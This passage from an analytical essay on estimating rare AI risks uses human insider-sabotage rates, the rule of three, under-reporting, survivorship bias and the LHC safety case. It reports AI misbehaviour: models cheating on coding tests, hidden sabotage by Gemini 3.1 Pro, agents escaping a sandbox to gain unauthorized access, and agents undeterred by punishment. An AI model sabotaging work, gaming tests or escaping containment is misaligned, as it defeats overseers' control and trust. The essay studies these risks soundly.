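|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The rest of the results do not support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these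 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. In addition, the four AI results are not really independent, because they all reflect rapid progress in language models.

Neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules use the last few years of a quantity as the comparison class for its next few years. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply.

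A later panel of experts also disagreed about the pace of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts were for much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies suggest when they warn that superintelligence is imminent.

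The AI questions that the tournament's forecasters got wrong were about what the systems can do. Those errors are a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a scenario implausible because the necessary abilities are decades away. They are much weaker evidence about what capable systems will do with their abilities, which is the source of most disagreement about extinction. Track records may never settle that question. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, even with one of the more sensitive scoring methods, it would take about a hundred million scored forecasts to detect the flaw in an otherwise perfect forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%.

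### Rules for choosing

It is safest to choose a class before looking up its rate. For the agent that sabotaged its project, a researcher might list cleared government staff, engineers who kept their access after losing a dispute, and contractors with little loyalty to the firm, with a reason for each. Someone who already knows that cleared staff offend at a rate of about one per million a year will find it much easier to think of reasons for or against using them. If the best class on the list has no data, as may well be true of the engineers, the researcher should report that instead of quietly switching to a class that has some.

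Several comparison classes are better than one if they are distinct. Freitas-Groff gave less weight to estimates that were largely two versions of the same thing. Without that adjustment, an advocate could lower the average by counting ten kinds of asteroid as separate classes.

A comparison class whose members share the event's likely cause is more useful than one whose members share only a label. Car recalls and superhuman AI both fall under "products", but a faulty airbag and a system that pursues the wrong goal have little in common. In Freitas-Groff's data on large animals, 62% to 80% of megafauna species died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. If the suddenness of the arrival explains the difference, the overall rate of 50% describes neither situation well, and anyone using the analogy should first ask how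 suddenly advanced AI will arrive. Whether two cases share a cause depends largely on what prevented the event in the past, which is a separate step in the test.

Finally, researchers should report the full spread of estimates, the class that produced each end, and the method of averaging. A decision-maker can often use a spread without settling on a single number. In the notation used earlier, a precaution is worth its cost when *p* is greater than *c* / (*r* × *n* × *h*). Suppose a $1 billion disaster has one opportunity to occur each year, and a precaution costing $10 million a year would prevent half the harm. The break-even probability is then 2%. If the classes give 3% to 8%, the precaution is worthwhile whichever class is right. If they give 0.1% to 8%, whether it is worthwhile depends on the choice of class, and it is worth paying for better data.

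This calculation is least helpful for extinction. If extinction is a practically infinite harm, as some people believe, any probability above zero justifies almost any measure to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Freitas-Groff replies that the comparison does not fit, since the risk in most of his classes is far above the tiny probabilities that make such wagers suspicious. But his lowest combined estimate is 1 in 10,000, and people who accept every figure in his table could still disagree about whether that is tiny.

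## Working out what an empty record shows

Researchers may find no events in the comparison class they have chosen. The observed rate is then zero, but this doesn't show that the true rate is zero. A company that has gone 200,000 employee-years without a case of sabotage has good reason to think sabotage is rare among its staff. It can also calculate how high the true rate could be before an empty record would be surprising.

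### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability *p* on each of *n* occasions, and the occasions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others. The chance that nothing happens on a single occasion is 1 − *p*, so the chance that nothing happens on any of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

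(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, works well when *n* is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of operations. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car must cover without a death to be shown to be safe.

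For the company, the limit is 3/200,000, or 1.5 cases per 100,000 employee-years. At that rate, AI agents doing 2 million agent-years of similar work would produce 30 cases of sabotage. The empty record is therefore consistent with 30 cases even if the agents behave exactly like the employees. Using 99% confidence instead of 95% replaces the 3 with 4.6, which raises the figure to 46.

Thirty is an upper limit, and it would be a mistake to present it as a forecast. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate when the count is zero. In one of their examples, about 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in an avoidable death, and a hospital that has changed its treatment sees no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% for the hospital's risk, while their formula gives an estimate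 of 0.8%. For the company, the formula gives 0.2 cases per 100,000 employee-years, which would mean four cases in 2 million agent-years.

Quigley and colleagues also warn that combining several upper limits compounds their pessimism, which matters for scenarios with many links. If three links each have an empty record, multiplying their upper limits assumes that the data were misleadingly favorable for all three, and the chance of that is far below 5%.

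### Eighty quiet years

The rule of three doesn't give the probability that the true rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian reasoning, which combines how plausible each rate seemed beforehand with how probable the data would be at that rate.

If a hazard strikes once every 20 years on average, the chance of 80 years without a strike is 0.95^80, or about 2%. If it strikes once every 1,000 years, the chance is 0.999^80, or about 92%. After 80 years without a strike, someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should be 98% sure of the lower one. Even someone who began 90% sure of the higher rate should now give it only about a 14% chance.

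They barely help to distinguish an event that happens once in 1,000 years from one that never happens. The first has a 92% chance of being absent from the record, and the second is certain to be absent. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would raise their probability of "never" only from 50% to 52%. The distinction matters because once in 1,000 years is still far too often to ignore for a disaster that could kill millions.

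### Why the starting point matters

People who start from different assumptions usually end up with similar estimates when there are plenty of events to count, but they may not when there are none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the standard one.

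Several priors are meant to express no opinion, and many analysts use one of them to stay neutral, but these priors give different results when the count is zero. After ten patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit for the reaction rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior. Before any data are collected, the usual choices also give a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will react, which no radiologist would believe.

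Winkler and colleagues prefer to state what doctors already know. They suppose that, before seeing the data, a doctor would expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and be 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit is 0.11% instead of 1.8%, and the best estimate is 0.022%.

The whole difference between 1.8% and 0.11% comes from assuming that the new substance probably resembles the old one. This transfer is reasonable because chemists made both substances for the same purpose. But people disagree about whether AI systems resemble employees. A skeptic who starts from the human rate of sabotage will need very little data about AI to feel reassured, and should say openly that most of the reassurance came from the starting rate.

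Choosing the most pessimistic figure is not always the cautious option either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at about 1 in 4,300. Using that limit, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2%, compared with about 5% using a realistic rate based on expert advice. A developer could make the same mistake when a sabotage monitor raises its first alarm after thousands of runs without one. If the developer assumes a high false alarm rate to be on the safe side, they will underestimate the chance that the alarm is real.

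### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but software often fails in clusters. A driverless car that enters bad weather may make one mistake after another, and a program whose internal state is corrupt may keep failing until someone restarts it. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model a program whose chance of failing depends on whether it failed the time before. They find that a record without failures can sometimes justify less confidence in the program than a record with a few.

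If the runs are completely dependent, each one repeats the result of the one before, so a thousand successes provide no more evidence than one. A few isolated failures would rule this out and show that the runs were closer to a thousand separate tests.

Copies of the same system can also fail together. The OECD incident database entry *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* reports that a fault made more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stop suddenly on roads in Wuhan. For a common-cause failure like this, a day without incident across 100 taxis is closer to one trial than to 100.

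Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model for a year without sabotage. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 cases per 10,000 copy-years. But if a news event could lead every copy to commit sabotage at once, the developer has only one year of evidence about such events. The upper limit is then three such events a year, which offers no reassurance. Human employees share fewer weaknesses, although a pay cut or a political cause can turn many of them against an employer at once.

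Researchers may also not know the exposure, or may measure it in the wrong unit. Suppose that only 1% of the company's 200,000 employee-years involved someone who had lost a serious dispute and kept their access. The record then covers 2,000 relevant employee-years, and the upper limit for people in that position is 1.5 cases per 1,000 employee-years, a hundred times the limit for all employees. If AI agents are in that position equally often, the upper limit for 2 million agent-years is still 30 cases. If they are in it for 10% of agent-years, perhaps because their developers keep overruling them, the limit rises to 300. The choice of unit therefore matters most when AI systems face the dangerous situation more often than people did.

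A third problem arises when a few huge events cause most of the harm. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents in which people accidentally or deliberately exposed others, themselves or animals to dangerous pathogens. Many led to one infection or none. The flu outbreak of 1977–78, which the paper classifies as an accident, infected millions of people and accounts for nearly all the infections on the list.

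Averages from such records can be badly misleading. If a technology kills ten people a year in small accidents and a million in a disaster that strikes on average once every 1,000 years, its expected toll is 1,010 deaths a year. But an 80-year record would have a 92% chance of containing only the small accidents, and its average of ten deaths a year would then be about 100 times too low.

### Whether anyone would have recorded the event

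The calculations so far assume that any event that happened would have been recorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents say they had no burglary, burglary there is probably rare, but we know much less if only 10% of them answer.

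Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about incidents involving their own staff, and few cases become public. In US surveys that began in 2004, between a third and just over half of organizations said they had experienced an insider incident, a category much broader than sabotage, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022). The security company Proofpoint cites a survey of more than 500 executives in which 75% said they handled insider events internally, without lawyers or the police. Sometimes even the employer can't tell who was responsible, as 31% of organizations said of an incident in *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017).

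Laboratory accidents are easier to study because researchers can ask workers what happened and compare their answers with official reports. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* found that workers had not reported 13 of 29 accidents (45%). In *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya*, 37% of the staff who had experienced incidents had not reported them.

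The gap is wider for accidents with dangerous pathogens. Manheim and Lewis note that an earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of their 71 events. Accidents can go unreported because workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing funding, and governments fear embarrassment. Manheim and Lewis searched news stories, books and government documents as well as journals, but still expect their list to fall well short of the true number.

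Correcting the rule of three for under-reporting is easy with an estimate of *s*, the share of events that enter the record. The chance that an event happens and enters the record is *p* × *s*. An empty record limits that product to 3/*n*, so the limit on *p* is 3/(*n* × *s*). If the company's records would capture only a tenth of sabotage cases, its limit rises tenfold, from 1.5 to 15 per 100,000 employee-years, and the ceiling for 2 million agent-years rises from 30 cases to 300. At the reporting rate for accidents among the animal workers, the limit would less than double. Someone who relied on the medical literature for pathogen accidents would have to multiply the limit by at least 24.

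The right correction depends on how easily the event can be hidden. A bank may be able to hide a clerk's dishonesty, but everyone would notice if the bank collapsed, so it would be wrong to multiply the limit by ten for a collapse. A competent saboteur, however, tries to make *s* as small as possible. An empty record sets almost no limit on how often sabotage as well hidden as Gemini 3.1 Pro's file of zeros occurs.

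### Near misses

Records that contain only completed disasters also leave out near misses. In 1979, American warning computers displayed a simulated Soviet attack from a training exercise as if it were real. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. Neither alarm led to war, so a count of nuclear wars caused by false alarms is still zero. Manheim and Lewis's list includes a biological example. In 2004 and 2005, test samples containing H2N2, the type of flu behind the 1957 pandemic, went to about 6,500 laboratories worldwide, and nobody was infected.

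Near misses let researchers split the rate of a rare disaster into the rate of close calls and the chance that a close call becomes a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious nuclear false alarm occurs every ten years, or eight times in 80 years. If each had a 1% chance of starting a war, the average rate would be one war per 1,000 years, and the chance of no war in those 80 years would be 92%. With a 50% chance each, the rate would be one war per 20 years, and the chance of no war would be only 0.4%.

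However, eight harmless alarms cannot show that the chance is as low as 1%. The 95% upper limit for eight trials is 31% per alarm, or about one war every 32 years. That is hardly better than the limit of one every 27 years from 80 quiet years alone. The alarms do give researchers something more specific to investigate, namely how officers decided to disbelieve each one and whether the next officer would have had the same reasons. People who cite near misses as proof of danger or as proof that safeguards work often skip that investigation.

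### Survivors

Some events would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that past frequencies therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have destroyed humanity. In their example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 100 such planets, 50 would have no eruption and keep their people, and people would survive on five of the other 50. Survivors looking back would find an eruption on 5 planets out of 55, or one in 11. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times that frequency.

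Ćirković and colleagues conclude that if nobody could survive an event, we should have no confidence in estimates of its probability based on history. Tegmark and Bostrom had already made a similar argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). Whatever the true rate of such disasters, anyone asking about it will find that their species has survived so far.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) replies that survival is itself evidence of a low rate, and that this cancels the bias. Suppose survivors look back over 11 periods of a million years, find one eruption, and want to know whether the chance per period is one in two or one in 11. Among planets that survive, a history with a single eruption is about four times as common when the chance is one in two (39% against 10%). This is the effect behind the figure of 5.5. But a planet has only a 0.14% chance of surviving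 all 11 periods if the chance of an eruption is one in two, compared with 39% if it is one in 11. Together, the two comparisons favor one in 11 by about 72 to 1. Those are exactly the odds someone would reach after getting one head in 11 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads was either one in two or one in 11.

According to Thomas, the 5.5 correctly gives the frequency that survivors should expect if they already know the true chance, but they should not multiply the frequency they find by it to estimate the true chance. Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. The Martian can infer a low rate of eruptions from Earth's history, and people on Earth have practically the same evidence. The argument depends on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, and Thomas expects some philosophers to reject that step. His position still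 seems stronger, because the alternative ignores that survival was unlikely if the danger was high.

An ordinary kind of survivorship bias is a bigger problem for most human records, and Thomas's paper helps to identify it. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. The fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. Their survival to 100 would be good evidence if the researcher had picked them at random when they were young. A survey of existing companies has the same problem, because it leaves out any firm that an insider destroyed. A study that follows companies from their founding avoids it.

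### What AI incident databases collect

People now apply the argument to the record of AI itself, as METR's reviewers did with Claude Opus 4.6. A handful of public databases are the nearest thing to a common record for AI as a whole. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where incident reports have made flying much safer. But airlines and their regulators have far better information than the AI databases, which rely mostly on news reports.

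Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and recognize it as an AI failure. A record has to survive and reach a person who will publicize it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half the cases passed each filter, fewer than 2% would get through all six, and the upper limit inferred from an empty record would be 64 times as high. In practice, the pass rate varies widely. A shocking chatbot reply in English may be in the database within days, while a credit-scoring system that penalizes poor districts in a non-English-speaking country may never appear.

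The two largest databases that Mengesha and colleagues examined work quite differently. The table compares them with a laboratory accident system that Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) describe in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*.

| Record | How cases arrive | Size | Exposure figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers submit mostly news articles, and human editors check them | 1,460 incidents | None |
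| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Language models sort clusters of news articles | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) | None |
| Laboratory Incident Notification Canada | Laboratories have a legal duty to report | 40 confirmed cases of contact with a pathogen or toxin in 2022 | Active licenses, giving 3.8 cases per 100 |

Neither total for AI is a simple count of events. The OECD's system groups articles from a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news months later can be counted as a second incident. It also includes articles about general trends. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), seven submitters supplied more than 70% of its incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that such databases overrepresent large,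 English-speaking companies. It found more incidents for OpenAI than for any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That may reflect OpenAI's fame and number of users as much as any special danger.

Without exposure figures, nobody can tell whether AI is becoming more harmful or people are using it more. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the two for conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in roughly 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations rose by two thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

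The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which at face value suggests a rare problem that grew sixfold in a year. The estimates suggest a very common problem that became less likely per conversation. They are rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to every chatbot, and under the researchers' own model the chance of such a trend was only 59%. But these errors are far too small to explain the gap between two entries and 2.4 million conversations.

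The data are worse for deliberate harm, because attackers do not announce how often they try and failed attacks rarely make the news. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine a trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Drug regulators face a similar problem, so they do not rely on voluntary reports for rates. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a side effect first appears after a drug goes on sale, their guidance is to apply the rule of three to the number of patients in the earlier trials. This can overstate the frequency, but the number of patients is known.

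New laws will fill only part of the gap. The EU requires some AI companies to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and catastrophic or security-related events, and it also doesn't require public disclosure. Developers are in a much better position. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they can collect comprehensive data about incidents with their own systems, and they also know how much people use those systems. The estimate for self-harm was possible only because OpenAI had published that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning or intent.

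## Asking whether what held people back would hold an AI back

An upper limit from the human record describes people who worked under certain constraints. Before applying it to an AI system, researchers should identify the constraint that kept the human rate low and ask whether it also binds the AI system. Suppose bank clerks hardly ever steal from accounts that require two signatures. If that is because the software rejects any transfer with only one signature, an AI clerk using the same software faces the same barrier, unless it can supply both. But if fear of prison deters the human clerks, their low rate of theft is weak evidence about the AI clerk.

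Most low incident rates have several causes. Suppose that 1,000 in every million employees would sabotage a project if nothing stopped them. Fear of punishment deters 900 of them, and access controls block 99 of the other 100, leaving one case per million. AI agents with the same inclinations but no fear of punishment would cause ten cases per million, because the controls would block 990 of their 1,000 attempts. Without the controls, they would cause 1,000. Researchers can't tell from the human rate alone how much each constraint contributed, so they need other evidence, such as the behavior of people who lacked one of the constraints.

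### Constraints of the world, of institutions and of the person

Constraints of the world, such as physics, limit anyone who attempts the act. Constraints of institutions depend on rules and the people who enforce them. Constraints of the person come from human abilities, needs and feelings. The table lists evidence that would show that each kind of constraint would also hold an AI back.

| Constraint | Evidence that it would also bind an AI system |
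|---|---|
| World: physics | The barrier follows from well-tested laws, whoever is acting |
| World: material supply | The system needs the same scarce materials, and sellers check every buyer |
| World: time for experiments | Simulations cannot replace the slow experiments |
| Institutions: law | Someone is liable for what the system does and can stop it |
| Institutions: audits | Auditors catch the sabotage that testers plant in the system's work |
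| Institutions: separation of duties | The second approver is a person or an unrelated model, not another copy |
| Person: skill | The system fails at the task even when testers try hard to help it succeed |
| Person: fatigue | The system's work gets worse over a long task |
| Person: conscience | The system refuses to do harm when it could gain and seems unobserved |
| Person: fear of prison | The threat of a penalty changes the system's behavior |
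| Person: need for helpers | The task still requires people who could refuse |

Of the constraints that held people back, those imposed by the world usually carry over to an AI best, and those that depend on the person carry over worst. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested punishment in a simulated town where every resident was an AI agent running on a Grok model. Punishing an agent for a crime did not change what it did next. In one study, punished agents committed their next crime after a median of one hour of game time. When software blocked criminal acts instead, there were no crimes. The evidence about punishment is narrow, because it comes from one family of models and mostly from one agent whose instructions encouraged crime.

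*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) also found little clear effect from being watched. Ozer and Nti gave five models 20 coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. In half the runs, they told the model that a human auditor would review every file change. The warning made no statistically reliable difference. Two Claude models never cheated, while the other three cheated in 65% to 86% of runs.

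However, some of this cheating may have come from confusion about the instructions. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, seven models completed 280 runs without cheating. A model that cheated because consequences didn't deter it would probably have ignored that sentence too.

The same experiment shows how to test for a conscience, which models might partly acquire by imitating people. GPT-5.6 never chose the dishonest option when the researchers asked it about workplace dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of the coding runs. A model's stated principles may not predict its behavior, so researchers need to observe what it does when it has a chance to cheat.

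AI can also weaken the constraints on the people who use it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people requested more cheating when they could get a machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. A manager who wants an employee to falsify figures usually has to ask, and the employee may refuse or report it. AI could similarly remove the need for helpers in a coup or for skill in a biological attack, even if the motive is entirely human.

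### What cosmic rays showed about the collider

The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the physics laboratory CERN, is a good model for reasoning from an empty record. The LHC smashes protons together at almost the speed of light, and some people feared that this would create microscopic black holes that could grow and consume the Earth. No laboratory had produced such energetic collisions before, so the clean record of earlier machines gave little reassurance.

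Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the atmosphere countless times with collision energies above 100 TeV (trillion electronvolts), while the Large Hadron Collider reaches at most 14 TeV. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, the Earth should have vanished long ago.

Critics noted that a cosmic ray hits a particle almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at enormous speed and might fly past or through the Earth. The LHC collides two beams head-on, so some of its products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth's survival of cosmic rays might therefore show only that nothing dangerous had stayed.

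Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, worked out when this difference would matter. A black hole with an electric charge would lose energy to the matter around it and stop inside the Earth, or inside the Sun if it were too heavy for the Earth to stop. A neutral one would pass through both, so the survival of the Earth and Sun is evidence against danger only from charged black holes.

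Giddings and Mangano examined white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. Cosmic rays hit these stars too. If the black holes could consume the Earth within the Sun's natural lifetime, they would also have destroyed dense stars known to be at least a billion years old.

Magnetic fields complicate this comparison. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, explains that the fields of neutron stars can slow cosmic rays until their collisions are weaker than the LHC's. The fields of many white dwarfs do the same. Giddings and Mangano identified eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption least favorable to safety, such as the fastest possible black hole growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. The stars also avoid survivorship bias, since people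 would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs had disappeared.

A skeptic who cites employees' loyalty could respond to critics in the same way. If the critics say employees are loyal only because they fear prison, the skeptic can look for people who had similar access but little reason to fear prison, perhaps because they were about to move beyond the reach of the law. If these people also rarely committed sabotage, fear of prison was probably not the main constraint. If they often did, the critics have found a difference between employees and AIs that matters.

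### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful safety argument can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, the risk from that possibility alone is one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure.

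Experts do make such mistakes, even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. An influential safety analysis for an earlier American collider, the RHIC, put one risk below two in a billion per year after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. The RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored the effect of survivorship. Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, but nobody could have known beforehand that the correction would lower the estimate.

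Ord and colleagues anticipate the objection that errors can make a risk look too high as well as too low. They reply that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but nobody can be that sure an argument is free of mistakes.

A second, independent argument reduces the problem. Ord and colleagues credit Giddings and Mangano with three arguments in sequence. Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost instantly. If they don't, they should keep their charge, so the Earth or Sun would stop those made by cosmic rays. If both claims are wrong, the dense stars provide further evidence of safety. Ord and colleagues still wanted more analysis because the stakes were so high.

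The warning applies to claims that a technical barrier makes an AI hazard impossible. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-billion chance that an agent escapes from its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. If 1% of such calculations are flawed, and the agent escapes in 1% of the flawed cases, the chance of escape is about one in 10,000. Ozer and Nti cite an escape in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security test reached the public internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

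The correction matters much less for moderate estimates. A small chance of error barely changes a 10% estimate for sabotage.

### Comparing mechanisms

In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel studies how scientists carry results from one population to another. The easiest method, which he calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason it would not. A review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, objects that this makes ignorance an advantage, because people who know less about two populations can list fewer differences between them. The same objection applies to a skeptic who assumes AI agents are like employees until someone proves otherwise.

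A better method is to check that the same mechanism operates in both people and AI systems. But this can lead to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers would have to study AI systems to know that they resemble people in the relevant way, and if researchers could study the systems thoroughly enough, they would not need the human data.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages at which the two populations are most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxins, poisons made by mold, cause cancer in rats but not in mice. To find out which animal was the better model for humans, researchers compared how all three species break the poison down, because feeding it to people would have been unethical. The first stage was similar in all three. In the second stage, mice neutralized the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not, so researchers could conclude that the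 rat was the better model.

The late stages of an incident are often the most useful to compare, because earlier differences matter only if they affect what happens later. Researchers studying sabotage could start by checking whether a model exploits an unguarded opportunity for sabotage after being overruled. They might not need to know whether it resents being overruled the way an employee does.

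Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, warn that people often misunderstand mechanisms. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. In a trial, 4.5% of patients given one of two such drugs died of heart rhythm problems or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those given a placebo.

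Differences in setting can also change the outcome when the basic mechanism is the same. A nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu cut severe malnutrition among young children by at least a third. A similar program in Bangladesh had little effect, although the children's biology was presumably much the same. In Bangladesh, families often gave the extra food to other members, and the mothers the program taught often did not control the shopping. Similarly, an audit that works well on employees could fail on AI agents because of how the company uses them, even if both respond to audits identically.

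### Reweighting a human rate

Sometimes two populations respond alike but contain different mixtures of cases. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the example of a treatment that researchers have tested in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

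P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*)

*x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group. The asterisk marks the new population, "do" means someone deliberately applies the treatment, and Σ sums over all age groups.

The same formula can adjust a human rate of sabotage. Let *x* be access to a project, *y* sabotage, and *z* whether the worker has recently lost a serious dispute. Suppose employees commit 50 acts of sabotage per 100,000 employee-years after losing such a dispute and 0.5 otherwise. The table shows what happens if AI agents are in this position ten times as often as employees.

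| | Share of time after a lost dispute | Calculation | Cases per 100,000 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1% | 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.5 | About 1 |
| AI agents | 10% | 0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 0.5 | About 5.5 |

Reweighting corrects for how often AI agents face the situation, but not for the absence of a constraint that held people back, because it assumes that an overruled agent behaves like an overruled employee. If fear of punishment had cut both human rates to a tenth of what they would otherwise be, agents without that fear would cause about 55 cases, not 5.5.

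The formula can also fail when *z* only stands in for the real cause. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. The result needs adjusting if New Yorkers have better language skills because they are older, but not if they are the same age and learned earlier. The data could look identical in both cases, so researchers need to know how the difference arose.

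Length of service could mislead people about AI. Veteran employees may be unusually loyal because disloyal colleagues left or lost their jobs. A model that has worked as many hours has not necessarily gone through that selection, so the veterans' low incident rate may not apply to it.

To keep track of these assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. If they mark every mechanism, no result from the first population can support a conclusion about the second.

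### How people judge whether an incident applies

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) studied how people make this judgment about new AI products. Its system draws on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products to suggest past incidents that might be relevant to a product. The system originally compared eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users, along with the wording of the descriptions.

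GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, preferred RiskLens's suggestions to those of a method based on wording alone in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). For a digital wallet, for example, RiskLens suggested a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other users' private conversations. The simpler method suggested a dispute about images used to train an image generator. The chatbot case came from a different industry but involved a failure that a wallet could also have.

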